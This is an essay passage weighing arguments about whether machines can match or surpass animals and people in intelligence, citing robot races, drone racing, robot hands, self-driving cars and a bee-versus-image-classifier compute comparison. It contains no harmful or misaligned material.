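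Aircraft far exceed birds in both speed and carrying capacity. A peregrine falcon can dive at over 300 kilometres an hour, but in 1976 an SR-71 flew level at more than 3,500. An airliner carries hundreds of people, while no bird can carry even one. Someone in 1900 who took the falcon's speed as the limit for machines would have been wrong by a factor of about ten. The falcon's speed depends on what muscle and feathers can do and on how fast it needs to fly to catch a pigeon, so a natural record like this need not be a limit for machines.

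This refutes the general rule that machines cannot surpass animals, but it does not show that machines can surpass animals at everything. Some animal senses are already at a physical limit, such as those that can detect a single photon, because no detector can register less than one.

Aircraft also surpassed birds by giving up much of what birds can do. The SR-71 needed a long runway and a ground crew, whereas a sparrow can land on a twig, find its own food, heal its wounds and reproduce. No aircraft combines all these abilities, so the comparison leaves open whether one machine of a sparrow's size could do everything a sparrow does, let alone do it better. The comparison also works better for flight than for intelligence, because people agree on how to measure speed, height and load but not on how to measure intelligence.

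The comparison is still awkward for Landgrebe and Smith. They count the weather among the complex systems that nobody can model accurately, yet aircraft fly through it every day. Aircraft designers rely on the regular properties of air, and pilots and autopilots correct for the rest. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that a meadow or a city street contains far more kinds of surprise than the sky, but that is a difference of degree.

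### Chalmers's argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the reasoning behind Moravec's comparison a more exact form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using this ability.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A disaster, a ban or a lack of interest could stop people from building one. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution worked without foresight, so people, who can plan, should in principle be much faster. He accepts that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to duplicate.

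Landgrebe and Smith accept the first premise and reject the second. In their view, intelligence arose through an immense series of mostly chance events, driven by every living thing's urge to survive and reproduce. They say that nobody knows how to engineer that urge, and that nobody can recreate evolutionary pressures except in highly artificial conditions such as a Petri dish.

The point about the urge to survive is weak, because artificial evolution does not need such an urge. A program can test a set of candidates, copy the best ones with small random changes, and test again. In nature, too, selection acts on whatever makes imperfect copies of itself, and the urge to survive is more plausibly a result of selection than a requirement for it.

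The point about evolutionary pressure is better, and Shulman and Bostrom's estimate shows how hard a full replay of evolution would be:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. Adding other animals gives roughly 10²⁵.
2. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) for each second of the neuron's life.
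3. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life.
4. The total is 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the models of neurons are. The most powerful supercomputer at the time managed about 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could need far less computation, since much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and it often worked against larger brains because of the resources they require. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the total by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

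Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can simply rerun evolution, but the obstacle is the resources it would take, and it affects only one of the four routes to AI that Chalmers mentions. The others are copying a brain neuron by neuron, writing a program directly, and machine learning, and he doubts only that direct programming will succeed. Landgrebe and Smith concede that emulating intelligence would be "much easier" than emulating evolution, because intelligent life is less complex than the process that produced it. If so, the difficulty of repeating evolution is little evidence against the other routes, and their only argument against those is the one about complex systems.

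Shulman and Bostrom find a more serious problem with the second premise. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one inhabited planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Our own existence is therefore a poor guide to how easily intelligence evolves. However, philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and on one view our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

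Animals outside our own line of descent provide better evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows are also distant relatives of ours, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons might have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many possible reasons why it would be and should make people somewhat more confident that AI is feasible.

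Bees raise this difficulty less than people do. They are not our ancestors, so we would probably exist whether or not any insect could find its way home from a flower. Flight also evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, which suggests that it doesn't take unusual luck once animals have nerves and muscles. Chalmers's reasoning therefore gives more support to the idea of a machine matching a bee than to the idea of one matching a person. Both cases still require some optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for that optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution.

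### How far above people the limits might lie

A machine that matched people might not be able to surpass them, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the highest possible level of intelligence and stopped there. He also argues that people can usually improve on a method such as machine learning once it works. Copying brains is an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original.

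Walsh takes a middle view and leaves open how far above people any limits lie. In 2016 he expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so his doubts concern an intelligence explosion. One of his reasons is that improvements may shrink. If a machine's first redesign adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

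which never exceeds 2, however many redesigns there are. Chalmers considers a less generous case, in which successive gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the machine would end up only about 21% above its starting point. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he doubts that they would set in so early, since fairly small differences in ability among people seem to make a large difference to what they can design.

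Walsh is right that knowing a limit exists does not tell us where it is. But we already know that the limit for machines is far above the human level for some abilities, including speed, storing facts and copying skills. His uncertainty is more justified for the quality of reasoning, because nobody has a scale for measuring the human level and the maximum.

A mathematical bound on intelligence does not necessarily show how close people are to it. Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. He argues that the best learner chooses the "weakest" rule that gives the right answers, meaning the one that rules out the least. The learner's physical make-up limits how weak a correct rule can be, which sets an upper bound on intelligence. Bennett concludes that AI will be "safer, but more limited" than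 theorists have supposed. But he does not work out how near people are to the bound, and he says that no real system could reach it. His proof also treats all tasks as equally likely, much like the theorem that Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply to Chollet, rejected as a guide to the real world.

François Chollet now thinks people are already fairly close to the upper limit of intelligence, according to Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In a 2026 post that Towell quotes, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into general knowledge. He says this ratio has an upper bound, and that increasing it is like "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. He accepts that machines have faster processing and better memory, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools such as notebooks and databases.

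Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but cannot help anyone think about all of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how thousands of parts affect one another. People had worked on this problem for decades with supercomputers and had not solved it. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people use. But even if Chollet is right about the ratio, Griffiths's argument gives a reason why it may matter less for machines. A creature with one short life must learn from few examples, but a machine with a worse ratio can still learn more if it has a thousand times as much experience.

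Yudkowsky and Soares place the limits much higher. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the same online supplement, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks, but they deny that these bottlenecks will happen to lie near the human level. They return to Yudkowsky's comparison of people with chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a large gap can exist between two kinds of mind, but it can't show that an equally large gap is possible above us.

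Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", compare AI with people who are using AI, so like Chollet they count the tools on the human side. They see no useful sense in which a machine would be more intelligent than such people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* summarises their position as the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and argues against it. Comparing AI with people who use it is reasonable while those people contribute something the machine lacks, but the comparison would be empty if the machine did all the work.

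Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in 2025: AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* argues that both predictions are already wrong or soon will be. Even if they turned out to be right about forecasting, the reason might be that elections are hard for anyone to predict. The limit would then come from the world, and would be little evidence of how intelligent a machine can be.

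## How well machines now sense and move compared with animals

Robots can now outrun any person and beat champion drone pilots at racing, but they still fumble with light bulbs and rubbish bags. Many of the performance figures come from the companies that built the robots, and nearly every test left out something that an animal has to deal with.

### Running

In 2025 the fastest robot at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. A year later a Tiangong Ultra robot won the same race in 8.64 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). Robots also beat the human records at 400 and 1,500 metres. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that earlier, in April 2026, a self-steering robot from the phone maker Honor ran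 a half-marathon faster than any person had.

| Distance | Fastest robot | Human record | Robot's average speed | Human's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

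The gap between robots and humans is largest at 1,500 metres. Because muscles tire, the human record-holder at that distance ran about a fifth more slowly than the record-holder at 400 metres, while the winning robots kept almost the same pace over both distances.

Some animals still run faster than legged robots. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012, and an ostrich, which runs on two legs, can reach about 19 metres a second. Honor's robot Lightning has reached 14.5 metres a second, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Honor had lengthened the robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games.

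The races took place on a flat indoor track without obstacles, and the robots could not stop at the end, so they ran at full speed into a padded barrier. After one heat, Tiangong Ultra stumbled into the crowd, and helpers carried Lightning off on a stretcher. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the sprint a milestone. But he thought it was harder and more important for a robot to stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle and recover from a mistake, all of which cats can do.

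### Drone racing and ball games

Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that their drone Swift had beaten three human champions in head-to-head races. Swift won 15 of 25 races through a course of seven gates, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time. It used only an onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. It learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. In April 2025 a single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

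The racing drone Swift knew in advance where the gates were and needed lighting similar to that in its training. A human pilot who clipped a gate could often fly on, but Swift had never learned to recover from a crash. The races showed that Swift reacts faster and controls its flight more precisely than a person. They did not test whether it could fly through an unknown place, whereas a goshawk can chase a pigeon through a wood without a map of the trees.

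Ball games test how well a robot responds to an unpredictable opponent. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot of 2024 played 29 people it had not played before and won 13 of the matches, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Sony's robot Ace has since won matches against elite players. Badminton is harder for a machine because the player has to run. In 2025 a four-legged robot with one arm, from ETH Zurich, kept up rallies of as many as ten shots with a person, about the same as a casual player. Dragonflies are a more demanding comparison because they catch as many as 95% of the insects they chase.

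### Flight at the size of an insect

A honey bee weighs about a tenth of a gram, cruises at around 7 metres a second and carries its own fuel. Flying robots about this size have improved quickly, but the best ones depend on equipment in the laboratory.

Kevin Chen's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds some of the most agile insect-sized flying robots. In January 2025 it reported that a robot weighing three quarters of a gram had hovered for about 17 minutes, over a hundred times longer than earlier robots of its kind. In December 2025 it reported that a new control program let such a robot reach about 2 metres a second and turn ten somersaults in 11 seconds. For comparison, a fruit fly can swerve through 90 degrees in about a twentieth of a second. The MIT robots drew their power through a wire. Cameras around the room tracked their position, and an external computer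 worked out how to move the wings.

Carrying a power supply is much harder. In 2019 a Harvard group flew a robot weighing about a quarter of a gram without a wire. It ran on tiny solar cells under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight, and stayed up for less than a second.

Larger drones can carry both a battery and a computer, and some already use insect methods to find their way. In 2024 researchers in Delft described a 56-gram drone that retraced routes of up to 100 metres indoors, using less than a kilobyte of memory for the route. It stored a few low-detail pictures on the way out. On the way back it estimated how far it had flown, as ants do by counting steps, and whenever it came near a place where it had taken a picture, it moved until the view matched. Each match cancelled the error that had built up since the last one. The drone weighed about 560 times as much as a bee,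 and its routes were a small fraction of the distance a bee can fly.

### Handling objects

Robot hands have made slower progress than robot legs. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as saying that robots can perform acrobatics that are very difficult for people, while "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very hard for them. A running robot touches only the ground, usually a hard surface, with the soles of its feet, and engineers can simulate that contact fairly well, but a robot's hands have to handle objects of many shapes, some of which bend, slip or break.

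The best factory result so far comes from Google DeepMind, which in November 2026 announced a new model for controlling robots. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Apollo 2 worked on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car required, succeeding 96% of the time. If that figure counts single brackets, a tray of ten would be free of mistakes only about two times in three. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

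The job was a real one, but the robot repeated a single task with one family of parts, after some weeks of extra training. On its page for the model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company speaks of "human-level dexterity". Its own results from July 2026, for the previous version, were much more uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them for a humanoid with five-fingered hands:

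- unscrewing a light bulb: 92%
- tying a rubbish bag: 44%
- closing a zip-lock bag: 40%
- screwing in a light bulb: 36%
- using a dustpan: 32%

DeepMind says that the November version succeeds between 30% and 100% more often than earlier ones, depending on the task. Even if it doubled the earlier success rate for screwing in a bulb, it would still fail more than a quarter of the time, while an adult hardly ever fails. Calling robot hands "human-level" in general is therefore an exaggeration, though it may be fair for some tasks.

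A machine working on a single household task can do far better. In July 2026 the start-up Sunday Robotics said that its wheeled robot Memo had folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes it had never entered. The items ranged from baby clothes to large towels and included types of garment it had not trained on. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), people first demonstrate the skill while wearing gloves with the same shape and sensors as the robot's hands, and a group of robots then improves on it by practising. The figure is the company's own, but it bears directly on the common complaint that trained robots fail as soon as they leave the laboratory. In November The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* remarked that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet, and Sunday does not yet consider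 Memo reliable at vacuuming, fastening zips or making coffee.

Machines score much lower on tests that cover many chores. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that Stanford University's 2026 survey of AI found that the best systems completed almost 90% of the tasks on RLBench, a fairly simple simulated test. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household activities, the best score was 12.4%.

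### Language models in control of robots

Most of these robots run on models trained specifically to move them. In November 2026, for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine general-purpose language models in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot by writing and running code. They each had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save notes. They each then made ten scored attempts at each task, in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

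Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* compares how well nine models controlled a humanoid robot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse without hitting packages, and Astra also had perfect scores on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models placed five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. They moved boxes only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. When the testers added a breakable dish and warned the models about it, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

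In the test, a separate program kept the robot balanced, which made balancing much easier for the model than it is for an animal. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a program that can already move the robot. The human brain divides the work in a similar way, since nobody plans each muscle movement while walking. The score of 61 therefore measures how well the model decides more than how well it moves.

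Another test, Robots' Last Exam, covered whole jobs such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results, from 28 November 2026. When the models could move two free-floating grippers and a camera anywhere, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 jobs and Astra finished one. When they had to control a simulated robot body, whose arms had limited reach and could bend only in certain ways, none of the nine models finished any.

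Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks (58%) that the testers had set up separately. A job of five such steps, each with a 58% chance of success, would succeed only about 6% of the time. Much of the failure on long jobs may come from moderate error rates compounding in this way, although the models also have to keep track of what they have already done.

Better controls can help as much as a better model. A project called Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. When the team let the same model set the speed of its movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. That is still far slower than a child, who can do the task in a few seconds. Understanding Robots'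 *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that an earlier Astra had to pause for seconds to compute each movement, and that the model is far too large to run on board a robot. DeepMind's new model also runs on distant servers, which adds a delay. A bee flying through grass has to react within a fraction of a second, using only its own brain.

### Brooks's doubts about hands

Rodney Brooks, who built the six-legged walker Genghis, doubts that present methods will produce skilful robot hands. His main reason, in a September 2025 essay on humanoids, is that they lack a sense of touch like ours. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people constantly rely on them to adjust their grip. Brooks points to an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it in about 7 seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs the fingertips, the same person takes about four times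 as long, despite seeing just as well. Companies train humanoids mostly on video of people working, which does not record what the hands feel, and Brooks thinks no amount of video will make up for that.

The roboticist Benjie Holson drew up 15 everyday tasks that he thought would force robot makers to go beyond cameras and simple grippers. Within months robots had done 11 of them. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had assumed that putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight alone, after training on more demonstrations.

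This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument, that a robot without touch cannot do delicate work at all. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because an operator guides the robot through each task hundreds of times before a model learns it, and completing a task for a demonstration is much easier than completing it every day in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brooks would expect DeepMind's low scores for bulbs and bags, since both tasks depend on feeling when something catches or slips. But in the match experiment, numb fingers slowed the person without stopping them, which suggests that touch makes such tasks easier but is not essential to them.

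If Brooks is right, developers need to build hands with better touch and collect data from them, as Sunday has begun to do with its gloves. Like Brooks, Understanding AI expects slow progress. It predicts that the remaining problems will take many years, perhaps decades, to solve.

Another of Brooks's doubts has held up less well. In an undated interview that *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* reproduces, he said, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." Yet an earlier version of Astra, a general model, was briefly the top-rated system on RoboDojo, a robot-control test, ahead of models built for robots. The model itself chose the gripper's exact positions. Brooks could point out that such models also train on images, and that they still do worst at grasping, which he counts among the hard problems.

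### Self-driving cars in San Francisco

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2021 that no machine can cope with an open environment. Self-driving cars are a direct test of this argument because Landgrebe and Smith chose them as an example. They accepted that missile defence works, since an incoming missile obeys Newton's laws and its variables stay the same. But they thought driving in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco or on the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe was different. A flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble across in thick fog. They held that no training data could prepare the car for such events.

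Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By the end of September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo estimates that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over the first 25 million miles than for human drivers. The distance driven is still too short to compare fatal crashes, because American traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles.

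Something close to Landgrebe and Smith's example of the running child happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The figure for the human driver comes from the company's model and calls for some caution, but the car did respond sensibly.

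Other incidents fit their warning better:

- **Fog.** In April 2023 several driverless Waymo cars stopped in a San Francisco street in dense fog and blocked the traffic.
- **A pedestrian thrown by another car.** In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then misjudged what kind of collision it had been in and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.
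- **School buses.** In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to correct this.
- **A power cut.** Also in December 2025, a blackout put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they often asked a human assistant to confirm. So many asked at once that a queue built up, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

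A human driver would be unlikely to make most of these mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith predicted something similar for conversational machines, which they expected to fail in ways that people do not. They were right to warn that rare events will cause trained systems to make mistakes, but wrong to conclude that training could not produce a car that drives itself in San Francisco, at least by the ordinary standard of driving more safely than people do.

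A self-driving car can handle many hazards that it never met in training and that nobody listed in advance. It can brake for a solid object ahead without knowing what the object is, and it can usually slow down or stop if it cannot interpret its surroundings. Stopping is sometimes the wrong choice, as the blackout showed.

Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that the cars depend on people. Waymo maps each city in detail before it starts a service, and its staff send guidance to cars that are stuck, although the company says that the car keeps control of the driving. But the maps do not show pedestrians, so the cars must still detect them. Landgrebe and Smith could also reasonably reply that driving is a narrow skill, and that they always allowed that narrow AI would be useful. But in the same paper they named the self-driving car as an example of an agent in an open environment, so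 they cannot easily reclassify it as narrow now that it works. The mountain part of their example remains largely untested, since none of Waymo's main cities up to September 2025 has mountain passes or regular snow.

Even a machine not trained to drive can steer a car a little. In September 2026 three engineers connected language models to a Toyota Corolla in an empty car park and asked them to steer it round cones, while one engineer kept a foot over the brake. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place, sans entraînement* reports that only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. That attempt took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, and a person would have needed less than a minute.

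### A bee-sized machine that forages alone

No machine the size of a bee can leave home in the morning, find its own fuel several kilometres away, return, and do the same the next day. Engineers have not come close to combining the abilities this requires, though they have achieved several of them separately. They have built machines that fly with agility while attached to a wire, machines that fly without a wire for less than a second, and a drone hundreds of times heavier than a bee that navigates like an insect.

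Power is the most obvious obstacle. A gram of sugar holds nearly 20 times as much energy as a gram of lithium battery, and a bee refuels at every flower. But bees show that a flyer of this weight can carry enough energy, so the problem lies with batteries and tiny motors and is not a ceiling set by physics. A robot might need to burn fuel, as a bee does, and nobody yet knows how to make a good engine that small, so the problem could last for decades.

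Control may be easier, at least in principle. Marshall and Barron argue that robots running on very large models will always be prone to acting on false beliefs about their surroundings, and so will need either human supervisors or a place away from people. The San Francisco blackout illustrates how much supervision can matter. Memo's record in unfamiliar homes is some evidence against their argument, though mistakes in folding shirts do little harm. The Delft drone shows how little memory a machine needs to navigate by an insect's method.

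Bees also keep flying for weeks without maintenance, on wings that fray as they age. Sprinting robots that have to be carried off the track are much less durable. Most industrial robots still follow a fixed script or a human operator, as Epoch AI points out. If there were a real ceiling, progress would probably stall at about the same level whatever method engineers tried, and nobody would be able to name a cause. But the robots' winning time for 100 metres fell by 60% in a year, Robocurve doubled a robot's success rate without changing its model, and engineers can say fairly precisely why a robot drops a dish or why a tiny flyer needs a wire. Hands and very small machines have improved more slowly than legs and cars, and sceptics about the timetable are most likely to be right about them.

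## Bees and image classifiers compared on the same task

No bee-sized robot can forage alone, but foraging tests engines and wings as much as intelligence. Sorting pictures into categories tests far fewer things, and both bees and computers can do it. In 2020 and 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used this task to compare a bee and a computer on the same scale. This seems to be the only such attempt.

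### Cotra's assumption

Shor was testing an assumption behind a well-known 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. Cotra predicted when AI might transform the world by estimating how much computing a brain does and when developers could afford that much. Her method assumes that a machine with an animal's computing power should perform about as well as the animal. As evidence, she pointed out that image-recognition programs seemed about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing.

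The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the task. Shor estimates that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computing as a desktop computer, but we learn little from that about anything except arithmetic. Shor wanted a task that required real learning and chose few-shot learning (learning to recognise a new category from only a few examples), mainly because scientists had already tested both bees and machines on it.

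### The bees in the maze

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published the bee experiment in 2004. Their maze had three chambers in a row. A bee entering the maze saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in it into the second chamber. From there it could see, through a transparent sheet, four pictures on the back wall of the third chamber. Each picture had a tube in the middle, and only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice.

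The four pictures always showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, the bees had to find an exact copy of the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, they chose correctly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then made the task harder by making the correct answer a different picture of the same category, such as another landscape if the sample was a landscape. The bees still scored about 60%, even with pictures they had never seen, although nobody had trained them to sort by category.

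Zhang's group ruled out several simpler explanations. When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they were not finding the sugar by smell. They could also match a colour picture with grey ones. In a separate test, bees learned to distinguish two pictures from the same category, so they were not grouping pictures merely because they couldn't tell them apart.

A score of 60% probably understates how well bees learn. Shor calculated that each picture took up so little of the bee's view that the bee saw it at about 20 by 20 pixels. The bees did no better when the answer was an exact copy of the sample, which suggests that something other than the categories limited their score. Poor eyesight may be the reason, or bees may sometimes recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else, or both.

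### The classifier

For the machine, Shor used a program from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). A neural network called a ResNet-12 turns each picture into a long list of numbers describing its features, and a much simpler program uses these lists to draw boundaries between categories. The network learns its features from thousands of small practice tasks, and they stay fixed when the program is later given new categories.

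The pictures were colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in categories such as aeroplanes and cats. The program was trained on 80 categories with 600 pictures each. In the test, it received one labelled picture from each of five new categories and had to sort other pictures into those categories. It sorted 72.8% of them correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, so Shor converted the bees' score of 60% with four options to about 55% with five. The conversion treats a choice as a set of separate yes-or-no judgements, one for each category, with a fixed rate of error. The program therefore did better than the bees, but they were tested on different pictures. Shor thought the bees' pictures were probably a little harder, because the two kinds of flower looked so alike. Shor had chosen this program because its score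 was the closest to the bees', and other programs at the time reached about 90%.

### The factor of 1,000

A brain does not perform arithmetic as a computer does, so Shor estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a brain and match its performance. Shor used figures from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and assumed that imitating a bee neuron takes as much arithmetic as imitating a human one.

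1. Neurons: 1 million neurons × 10,000 FLOP per second each = 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.
2. Synapses: 1 billion synapses × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP per signal = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per second.
3. Share of the brain: the mushroom bodies, where much of a bee's learning happens, hold about a third of its neurons. A third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per second.
4. Time: a bee that takes 5 seconds to choose uses 4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

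Shor estimated the program's computing from a similar network, ResNet-18, which needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Shor scaled this down to about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP because the program had fewer layers and used a smaller picture. The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computing as the program.

### How the guesses move the answer

Shor did not expect a bee to do worse than a machine on this measure, and warned that the estimate was very uncertain. Zhang's group did not report how long the bees took to choose, so Shor worked out that a whole visit lasted at most about 30 seconds and picked 5 seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". Carlsmith's figures also range widely, from 100 to 1 million FLOP per second for a neuron, from 0.1 to 1 signal per second for a synapse, and from 1 to 100 FLOP for a signal. The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

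| Change | Bee (FLOP per choice) | Program (FLOP per picture) | Bee ÷ program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shor's estimate) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| Lowest costs for neurons and synapses | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ | about 17 |
| Highest costs for neurons and synapses | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | about 90,000 |
| The bee decides in 1 second | 4 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ | 200 |
| The task uses 0.3% to 10% of the mushroom bodies | 6 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ | 3 to 100 |
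| Direct count of the ResNet-12's operations | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁹ | about 20 |
| A smaller network that scores 55.5% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | about 700 |

Carlsmith guessed that 0.3% to 10% of the human visual cortex does the work of an image classifier, and nobody has measured the equivalent in a bee. The number of synapses matters much less than this percentage. Halving the count, in line with Marshall and Barron's estimate, would reduce the bee's total by little more than a tenth, because most of the total comes from the neurons.

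Shor's figure for the program is too low, but it is easier to correct than the guesses about the bee. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, report that a ResNet-12 needs about 525 million multiply-and-add steps for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. That is about 10⁹ FLOP, counting two per step. Adding up the layers that Lee and colleagues describe gives almost the same number. Scaling down from ResNet-18 gave too low a figure because that network shrinks its picture at the start, while the ResNet-12 runs its first layers on the full picture. This correction alone cuts the factor from 1,000 to about 20.

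But the ResNet-12 also scored much higher than the bees, so a fairer comparison would use a program that only matches them. Lee and colleagues list an older, much smaller network that scored 55.5% on the same test, almost exactly the bees' converted score. Judging by the size of its layers, it needs roughly 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, which brings the factor back up to about 700. Shor's answer therefore still holds, but partly by luck, and only for a program that performs worse than the one Shor chose.

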